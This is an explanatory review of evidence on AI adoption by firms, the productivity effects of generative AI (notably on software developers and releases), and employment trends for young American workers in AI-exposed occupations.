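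The official American source on AI use by firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which goes out every two weeks and gets about 20,000 responses. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". By September 2025, 10% of firms answered yes. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that the question's wording distinguishes a business that needs AI to make its product from one that uses AI only to automate customer service.

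The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 17%. Reported use rose by 159% among manufacturers, compared with 47% in professional services, perhaps because a factory can use AI to write adverts long before it uses it on the production line. A study that spanned the change without correcting for it would show a false surge in adoption in November 2025.

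In October 2026, the wording changed again because of an executive order. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change has made little difference so far: the share was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 25.0% in the one covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

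The bureau's Annual Business Survey, which Chequer and colleagues linked to tax forms, covers far more firms but comes out less often. Its 2018 edition reached 850,000 firms and asked about five technologies, such as machine vision and voice recognition. McElheran, Li and colleagues found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6% of firms used any of them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects similar figures through national surveys of IT use, but only from firms with at least ten staff, so its rates aren't directly comparable with BTOS rates.

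Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, over twice the BTOS rate for that month. The data seem to come from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and accounting software, and its customers may well be keener on new technology than the average firm. Spending data also miss staff who use free chatbots, and they count subscriptions that nobody uses.

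Job adverts are another source, and they go back many years. An advert that asks for AI skills is a sign that a firm is building AI systems or wants people who can use them. But a firm that buys ChatGPT for its existing staff may never post such an advert.

### Why firm and worker figures differ

These American figures are all from around the end of 2025, because the differences are easiest to see at a single point in time. Some come from Allen and the rest from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on an expanded edition of BTOS.

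| What is counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms where workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | 41% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | Allen |
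| Workforce at firms that use large language models, according to executives | 54% | Allen |
| Workforce at firms that use any AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

Firm size explains part of the gap. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees, and they are the most likely to use AI. An ordinary percentage of firms counts every firm equally, so it mostly reflects small businesses. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the BTOS figure from 18% to 32%.

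Allen suggests that firm size explains a considerable share of the difference between BTOS and the survey of executives. The weighted figure, which the Census Bureau published a month after Allen's note, suggests a smaller share. It closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, or about a quarter. The rest must come from who answers and how they understand the question. BTOS asks only about the past two weeks, and about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the business uses AI. Some respondents may also think the question refers only to substantial use. Executives may feel some pressure to say that their company has adopted AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

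If 41% of workers use generative AI but firms that use AI employ only 32% of workers, many people must be using it at firms that say they don't. The Census Bureau also asks firms about AI use in workers' tasks, which captures some of this informal use, and the firms that report it employ 41% of workers. Both 41% figures could be right only if practically everyone at those firms used AI, but in most occupations fewer than half of workers do. Either firms don't know how much their staff use AI, or surveys like that of Bick and colleagues overstate it. The Federal Reserve's estimate of one in four workers would fit the firms' answers better.

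The choice of measure could determine what a study of employment finds. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their headcount. Once the researchers controlled for both, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations in firms' own reports, but they suggest that a study that counts firms as adopters because their staff use chatbots may be measuring the kind of adoption least likely to reduce headcount.

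## Does time saved on tasks become output for the firm?

American workers' estimates suggest that generative AI saves about 2% of all work hours. Employers gain only if workers use that time to produce something customers will pay for, or if the firm can pay for fewer hours. Experiments since 2023 have found large gains on individual tasks, but most executives report that AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity.

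### The early experiments

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks like those they did at work, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their texts 18% better. The weaker writers gained most, so the gap between them and the stronger ones narrowed.

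Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a similar pattern in a real workplace in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A software firm gave its customer-support agents an assistant that suggested replies. Some agents got it earlier than others, so the study used a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate its effect. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

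Neither result is yet a gain for a firm. In the writing experiment, nobody had to approve the text or send it to a client. Customer support is closer to a finished product, but the number of customer problems doesn't rise by 15% when agents work faster. Unless customers had been waiting or giving up, the firm saves money mainly by employing fewer agents.

Programmers have since become the most closely studied group, and the results for them vary more. Cui and colleagues found in field experiments that programmers with an AI autocomplete tool completed 26% more tasks. Becker and colleagues found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Both studies used tools that are now very out of date.

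### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

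The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. estimated AI's contribution using difference-in-differences, comparing developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. The gain grew with use, and output reached 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users saw no gain.

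This comparison leaves out anything that helped all developers at once, such as automated reviewers or better models. AI's contribution could therefore range from about 1.5 times, if none of the shared increase came from AI, to 2.09 times, if all of it did. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The average effect of adoption was only 14% and 18% under two stricter methods, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero.

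Developers don't seem to have split their changes much to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, although AI may write longer code, which could hide some splitting. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The increase was much larger in code created since 2022 (44%) than in older code (12%, not statistically significant). This may help explain why AI slowed down the developers in Becker's study, who worked on mature projects.

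Researchers disagree about which programmers benefit most from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million code contributions. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, the opposite of the pattern in writing and customer support. He et al. found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers.

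Total pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while output per developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people may have been managers returning to programming.

### Review, waiting and quality

The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company responded mostly by automating reviews.

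| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Longer waits also offset part of the gain. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

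Quality is harder to judge. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes were not unusually common after AI-written changes. These checks would detect a sudden collapse in quality, but not a security flaw that appears a year later or code that nobody at the company understands any more.

Using AI to review code creates new work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid. It found no sign that AI review had solved the problem of review volume. Some of the added work also falls on people who didn't choose to use the tools. Scientific American reports that engineers help colleagues finish incomplete AI-written software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up the time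 of open-source projects' core developers.

Workers can also spend saved time on other tasks or take it as leisure, which benefits them but may never appear in the firm's accounts. The software company's developers don't seem to have taken much leisure. They were active one more day a month than before, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers how they used the time they saved.

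### From code to software that people use

He and his colleagues had no data on releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers publish for others to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured both code and releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing.

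| Change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate |

The study's best-known result is that AI raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. These figures come from adding up the rows for commits and releases. The release total has no separate figure for agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Excluding those agents, the increase in commits is 145%, still far above the 30% for releases.

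Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. If the earlier stage delivers A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28, so the number of files changed should grow by a factor of

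[0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54

Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits. Repeating the calculation three more times gives 1.09 for releases, a 9% increase, which is close to the measured 10%. The researchers chose θ and σ to fit these results, so the match is not an independent test. With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that, presumably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

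The 30% figure calls for caution. Release counts don't measure how much software each release contains, and a team that publishes every month may add more to each version without releasing more often. The analysis of releases could include only the roughly 12% of agent adopters who had published a release before adopting. The result for supervised agents also varies by product. Releases rose by 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but barely changed among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents.

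App store data give some idea of whether people use the extra software. Before the spring of 2025, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users have no time to discover them. These figures don't cover improvements to existing apps or software that firms build for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

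The two programming studies differ on why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The other study, by He and colleagues, found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models appeared, though few non-users remained for comparison by then. If better models are the reason, results from 2025 probably understate what the tools of late 2026 can do.

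### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked the nearly 6,000 executives in their survey how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years. 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Across all firms, the average effect was a 0.29% gain in productivity and almost no change in employment. These averages are rough, because executives chose between five bands and the researchers counted any gain below 5% as 2.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have answered "no impact".

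The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and headcount a year ahead, but they may be less accurate about the effects of a technology that changes this fast.

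Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asking separately about output per worker, revenue and employment. Executives at firms with at least 500 employees estimated that in 2025 AI had raised output per worker by 2.1% but revenue by only 1.0%, and had barely changed employment. If these estimates are accurate, about half of the extra output had not turned into sales.

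Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind and doesn't capture some improvements in quality. Another possible explanation is that executives overrate a tool they have recently paid for. In the survey, gains in revenue per worker were larger at firms that adopted AI to improve products or reach customers, but had no clear link to adopting it to cut labour costs.

### Paying before the gains appear

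Economists call this kind of delay the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2021. A new technology often raises productivity only after a firm has cleaned up its data, redesigned its procedures and trained its staff. Accountants mostly record this work as a cost, although it creates lasting value. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later.

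A hypothetical firm has 100 workers and $20 million in revenue, or $200,000 per worker. In the first year, it assigns five workers to rebuilding its procedures around AI, and revenue falls to $19 million. Revenue per worker drops by 5%, even though nobody has become less efficient. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and revenue reaches $22 million. Revenue per worker is now 10% above where it started, but this figure leaves out the first year's investment, which helped to produce the gain. Revenue per worker therefore understates productivity in the first year and overstates it later.

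Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for this pattern using earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss quarterly results with analysts. They used a language model to search 340,361 calls for statements that the company was deploying or investing in AI, and counted a firm as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar firms in the same sector that never met this test.

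| Adopters' annual growth compared with matched firms, in percentage points | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Employment | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (marginally significant) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the first column as the dip in a J-curve, and the second as the start of the upswing together with the first signs that AI is replacing labour. Their interpretation fits the results, but the second column combines earlier adopters in their later quarters with firms that adopted only after ChatGPT, so the two columns don't follow one group of firms through a dip and a recovery. If the newer adopters never had a dip, the columns may differ because generative AI works differently from older kinds of AI, not because of a J-curve.

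The measure also depends on what managers choose to tell investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* analysed earnings calls in a similar way and concluded, according to CIO Dive, that managers' comments reflect investment and expected gains more than gains already made.

The J-curve is hard to disprove as long as any missing gain might still arrive. A fair test would follow the same firms for several years and record how much staff time they spend on reorganising. If the J-curve is right, firms that spend more time reorganising should see a deeper initial dip in productivity and a larger recovery.

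### When revenue per worker misleads

Growth in revenue per employee is roughly revenue growth minus employment growth. In Rice and Guerrini's results for the period since ChatGPT's release, faster revenue growth and slower headcount growth each contribute about 0.7 points, so nearly half of the improvement comes from slower headcount growth. That could mean AI is doing work that people used to do, but revenue per worker can also rise without any worker or machine becoming more efficient.

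Suppose the invented firm with 100 workers spends $8 million of its $20 million in revenue on supplies and services from other firms. The remaining $12 million is its value added, or $120,000 per worker. Each of the following five changes raises revenue per worker by 10 or 11%.

| What the firm does | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes and sells 10% more with the same staff and hours | $22m | 100 | $220,000 | Quantities sold, hours |
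| Raises prices by 10% and loses no sales | $22m | 100 | $220,000 | Prices |
| Replaces ten workers with a contractor for $1.2m | $20m | 90 | $222,000 | Spending on contractors |
| Cuts ten jobs and has everyone else work 11% longer | $20m | 90 | $222,000 | Hours |
| Dismisses ten people who were developing its next product | $20m | 90 | $222,000 | Leavers' occupations, later revenue |

Only the first case is a gain in efficiency. In the third, value added falls to $10.8 million but stays at $120,000 for each of the 90 remaining workers, so measuring value added instead of revenue avoids the false appearance of a gain. The last case is the most misleading because the firm looks more productive until it has nothing new to sell.

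Unlike value added, revenue per worker does not subtract what a firm spends on AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year.

Separating these cases requires company accounts as well as linked records. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, combined a survey of AI use at Italian firms with balance sheets and employer–employee records. Researchers can use such data to check whether a firm that adopted AI increased its purchases as its staff shrank, and which workers left. Prices and quantities usually have to come from other sources. For the software company, sales of each product would show whether customers paid anything for the extra features.

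## Have jobs exposed to generative AI lost workers in the United States?

Most executives say AI has not changed how many people their firm employs. But employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has weakened since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists disagree about how much it has weakened and whether AI is the cause.

### The payroll evidence

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of ADP's records that runs to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021. ADP gives each job title an occupation code. Titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, so the researchers used the same worker's code from another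 month where possible. They then ranked occupations by the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into fifths.

Employment in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. However, their sample slightly overstates job growth because it leaves out firms that closed, and employment in it has grown faster than national employment. Using a different exposure score, the Dallas Fed found that employment in the most exposed tenth of sectors had fallen by 1% since late 2022.

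The trouble in the ADP records is among workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, their employment fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. So for every 100 exposed jobs that young people held in November 2022, they held 89 in June 2026, and they would have held 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

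or 19%. Only about half of it is an actual fall in employment. The rest is growth that didn't happen. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

The 19% may also count some people twice. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer takes a warehouse job, exposed employment falls by one and less exposed employment rises by one. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%. But less exposed jobs grew at similar rates for older workers, so displaced graduates probably don't account for much of the 10%.

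### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

Earlier versions of the study gave a main estimate of a 13% shortfall, from data up to July 2025, and then 16%, from data up to September 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the 19%, because they came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm. By the simpler measure used for the 19%, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since grown by four percentage points.

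An invented example shows how the two methods can differ. A software company cuts every kind of job by 20%, while a restaurant chain expands every kind by 10%. Most of the software company's young staff are in exposed occupations, and most of the restaurant chain's are not. The simple measure shows a large gap, but the regression shows none, because exposed jobs did no worse than other jobs at either firm. If AI caused the software company to shrink, the regression misses that effect. If the company shrank because it lost a big customer, the simple measure makes AI look responsible.

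The regression results have also become less stable. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 11.7 log points for young workers in the most exposed fifth. They have since improved how they match jobs to exposure scores, filled in missing occupation codes and added newer data. The same specification now gives a decline of 5.3 log points, which is not clearly different from zero. For the second most exposed fifth, the decline grew from 10.5 log points to 12.8. With looser rules about which firms to include, the declines for the two groups are 6.8 and 11.3 log points, both statistically significant. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they write that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

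### Hiring, kinds of AI use and pay

The ADP records show who joins and leaves each firm every month. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for workers of all ages. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so departures don't explain the employment gap between them. The gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged between exposed and less exposed jobs after 2022.

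Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations to separate occupations where AI use is mostly automating from those where it is mostly augmenting. An increase of one standard deviation in the automating measure was associated with a fall in employment of about 10% for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4% for those aged 26 to 30, and close to zero for those over 40. Augmenting use showed no clear link to young workers' employment, but was associated with a 2.4% gain for workers aged 41 to 49. The researchers consider this age pattern their most direct evidence about how AI affects jobs, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it.

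The main labels date from March 2025, well after the decline began. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) makes the same comparison using a national household survey. Young people's employment did 4.5 log points worse in automating occupations than in complementary ones, but the margin of error ranged from 20 points worse to 11 points better.

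AI might hurt junior workers most because it has learned what textbooks teach but not what people learn on the job. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an AI model rate 7,514 job titles for how much they depend on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on practical knowledge. Only the second result remains statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

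Pay has barely changed compared with employment, and base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations. Changes in who is employed can distort averages, so the researchers also looked at two narrower groups. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but it did so at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious link to exposure. Employers may be reluctant to change salaries quickly, and the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

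### Government records

In *You're (not) Hired*, Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker found a similar decline using tables from LEHD, the bureau's linked records. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. A handful of sectors dominate the exposed group, but Tucker found the same association between exposure and young workers' employment within most sectors. Young workers' earnings growth also slowed slightly in the exposed industries.

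The 12% and the 19% measure different things. LEHD doesn't record workers' occupations, so a cleaner at a bank counts as exposed, while a bookkeeper at a building firm may not. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it would if workers were compared by occupation. But LEHD covers nearly all American employers, so the decline can't be limited to ADP's customers.

Tucker attributes the decline mainly to fewer hires, but Meng and Chen show that this finding depends on how one counts short jobs. They used the same government tables up to the end of 2025 and compared young workers in exposed industries first with young workers elsewhere and then with workers aged 35 to 44.

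| Contribution to young workers' relative employment, log points | Hires | Separations | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires and all separations | −4.6 | −19.1 | −23.7 |
| Only hires still there at the end of the quarter, and departures of people there at its start | −14.8 | −8.9 | −23.7 |

Someone who starts a job in July and leaves in August adds one hire and one separation to the first row and nothing to the second. Both rows show the same net effect, but departures look like the main cause in the first and hiring in the second. (The employment gap is 17.8 log points. The 5.9 not explained by hires and separations come from people ageing into or out of the group and from differences in how the tables count jobs.) Tucker used the second kind of count. The ADP records give some support to hiring as the main cause, since the gap there also came from hiring even though the records are monthly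 and so include many of these short jobs. But they leave out part-time staff.

### Interest rates and the technology slump

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, are among those who have suggested the rate increases as another possible explanation for the fall in junior jobs (*Looking for the Ladder*). Expensive credit discourages hiring, and firms may cut entry-level posts first.

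Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain young workers' weaker job growth in exposed occupations, using estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment reacts to rates. Exposed occupations were generally less sensitive, since the most sensitive ones include construction jobs that AI can hardly do. Young workers' employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and accounting for interest rates changed this gap only to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

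That evidence isn't quite enough to dismiss interest rates as an explanation. The sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Tucker used a different method and found that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points. Those changes did not seem to explain why hiring fell so quickly. Meng and Chen also tested the explanation but couldn't rule it out, because the industries they had classified as sensitive to interest rates didn't clearly lose more jobs when rates rose.

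A related explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. If so, leaving those companies out should shrink the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap was only slightly smaller without technology firms and practically unchanged without computer occupations.

### Trends from before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed jobs was already changing unusually before ChatGPT was released. During the pandemic, office staff could work from home while restaurants closed, so young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It then fell back as the economy recovered from the pandemic. In a study that started at the peak, this fall would look like an effect of AI.

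Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the recovery was over by November 2022, when the two groups were back at about their relative position of 2018 and 2019. Exposed jobs have lost 30 points since the peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the remaining 17 or so are a further decline that a return to normal would not explain.

There is contrary evidence from a study by Frank and colleagues. They used unemployment insurance records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate the risk that people in each occupation would claim benefits. According to Nemecek, they found that the risk for exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and stabilised after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that something other than AI was hurting exposed workers in 2022. It is less informative about graduates whom nobody hired, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits.

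The timing in the government records also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, relative to older workers in the same industries. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Some may have frozen recruitment because of what they expected AI to do, or the fall may have had another cause that coincided with the release. Tucker also found some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

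Meng and Chen's household-survey result is very fragile by one measure they calculated. It would stop being statistically significant if the two groups had drifted apart for other reasons by about 7% of the largest such drift before ChatGPT.

### Education and remote work

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the ADP result more than any other adjustment the researchers tested. It cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant.

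Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the time they spent learning online during the pandemic. If so, the smaller figures, which account for education, are closer to the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figures are better. The data can hardly distinguish between these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

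In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which education can't easily explain. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference by exposure. This suggests that some of the fall in graduates' employment has little to do with AI, or at least with what the exposure score measures.

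Remote work could reduce junior hiring because juniors learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so they are less worth hiring when everyone works from home. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis in the ADP data, accounting for remote work made the link stronger. Each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between 2019 and 2025, or 1.5 points after accounting for remote work. They also found slower employment growth for exposed young workers in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

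The two studies used different data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and defined juniors by role instead of age. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences reverses the result, so remote work remains a possible explanation.

### A weaker pattern in household surveys

ADP's customers are larger than the average American employer and employ more people in exposed occupations. Professional services, information and finance account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample, but about 22% in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau.

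Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for 2022 to 2024. They measured how much more slowly young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed.

| Gap in employment growth, percentage points | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
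| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The sources give similar results for offices but completely different ones for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the bureau changed its 2024 weights after revising its migration estimates. But an unweighted count of respondents still gives an overall gap of only 4.7 points, so the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. Young people may also have moved to small or new firms that ADP doesn't cover. Researchers in Sweden and Finland can avoid this problem by using records of the whole workforce.

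The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, gives a result between the two. Meng and Chen used it to reproduce the 19% measure as closely as they could and found a shortfall of about 13%, with a margin of error from 4% to 23%. They then subtracted the change among workers aged 30 to 49 to get a better idea of what is specific to the young. On that measure, the gap was 1.8 log points between ChatGPT's release and June 2025, though the survey could easily have missed a gap smaller than about 11. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the gap averaged 12.7 log points.

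Even in the later period, about as many young people worked in exposed jobs as in 2022. The gap opened because the number of young people in other jobs grew by 8%. When Meng and Chen weighted every combination of occupation and state equally, the gap shrank to 2 log points, which suggests that it may come from a few large occupations.

Household surveys also show where people were before they took a job. In January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, reported that the share of 20–24-year-olds working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Young workers in those jobs had not become more likely to lose them. The main change was that fewer people entered exposed jobs directly from outside the workforce, for example from university. If everyone missing from these jobs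 had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

Unemployment rates by occupation would not show such a change. The survey records unemployed people under their last job, so a computer science graduate who last worked as a waiter and has not found work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter.

### The same gap in earlier recessions

If generative AI caused the gap, the same industries shouldn't have shown it before generative AI. Meng and Chen tested this by applying today's exposure scores to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years after each, using the government tables for 21 states.

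| Change in employment, log points | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Gap specific to the young in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

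The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers minus the same gap for older workers. In the recent period, young workers did 22.5 log points worse in exposed industries than elsewhere, and older workers did 4.6 log points worse. The difference is about −17.8, allowing for rounding.

Generative AI can't have caused the first two gaps. The industries now classed as exposed seem to cut back on young workers in bad times even without it. But the latest gap opened while total employment was growing, and older workers in the exposed industries, who had lost jobs in both recessions, did not lose them this time. In 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that excluded the recession itself, the gap almost always stayed between −8.4 and +8.3. The latest gap, −17.8, is therefore unusual outside a recession, whether the cause is AI or a slump confined to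 certain industries.

Meng and Chen also reassigned the exposure scores at random to see how often chance would produce a gap this large. It did so 0.2% of the time when they shuffled the scores among all industries, but 12% of the time when they shuffled them only among industries in the same broad sector. Much of the pattern may come from whole sectors, such as finance, doing badly, rather than from the more exposed industries within each sector doing worse than the others.

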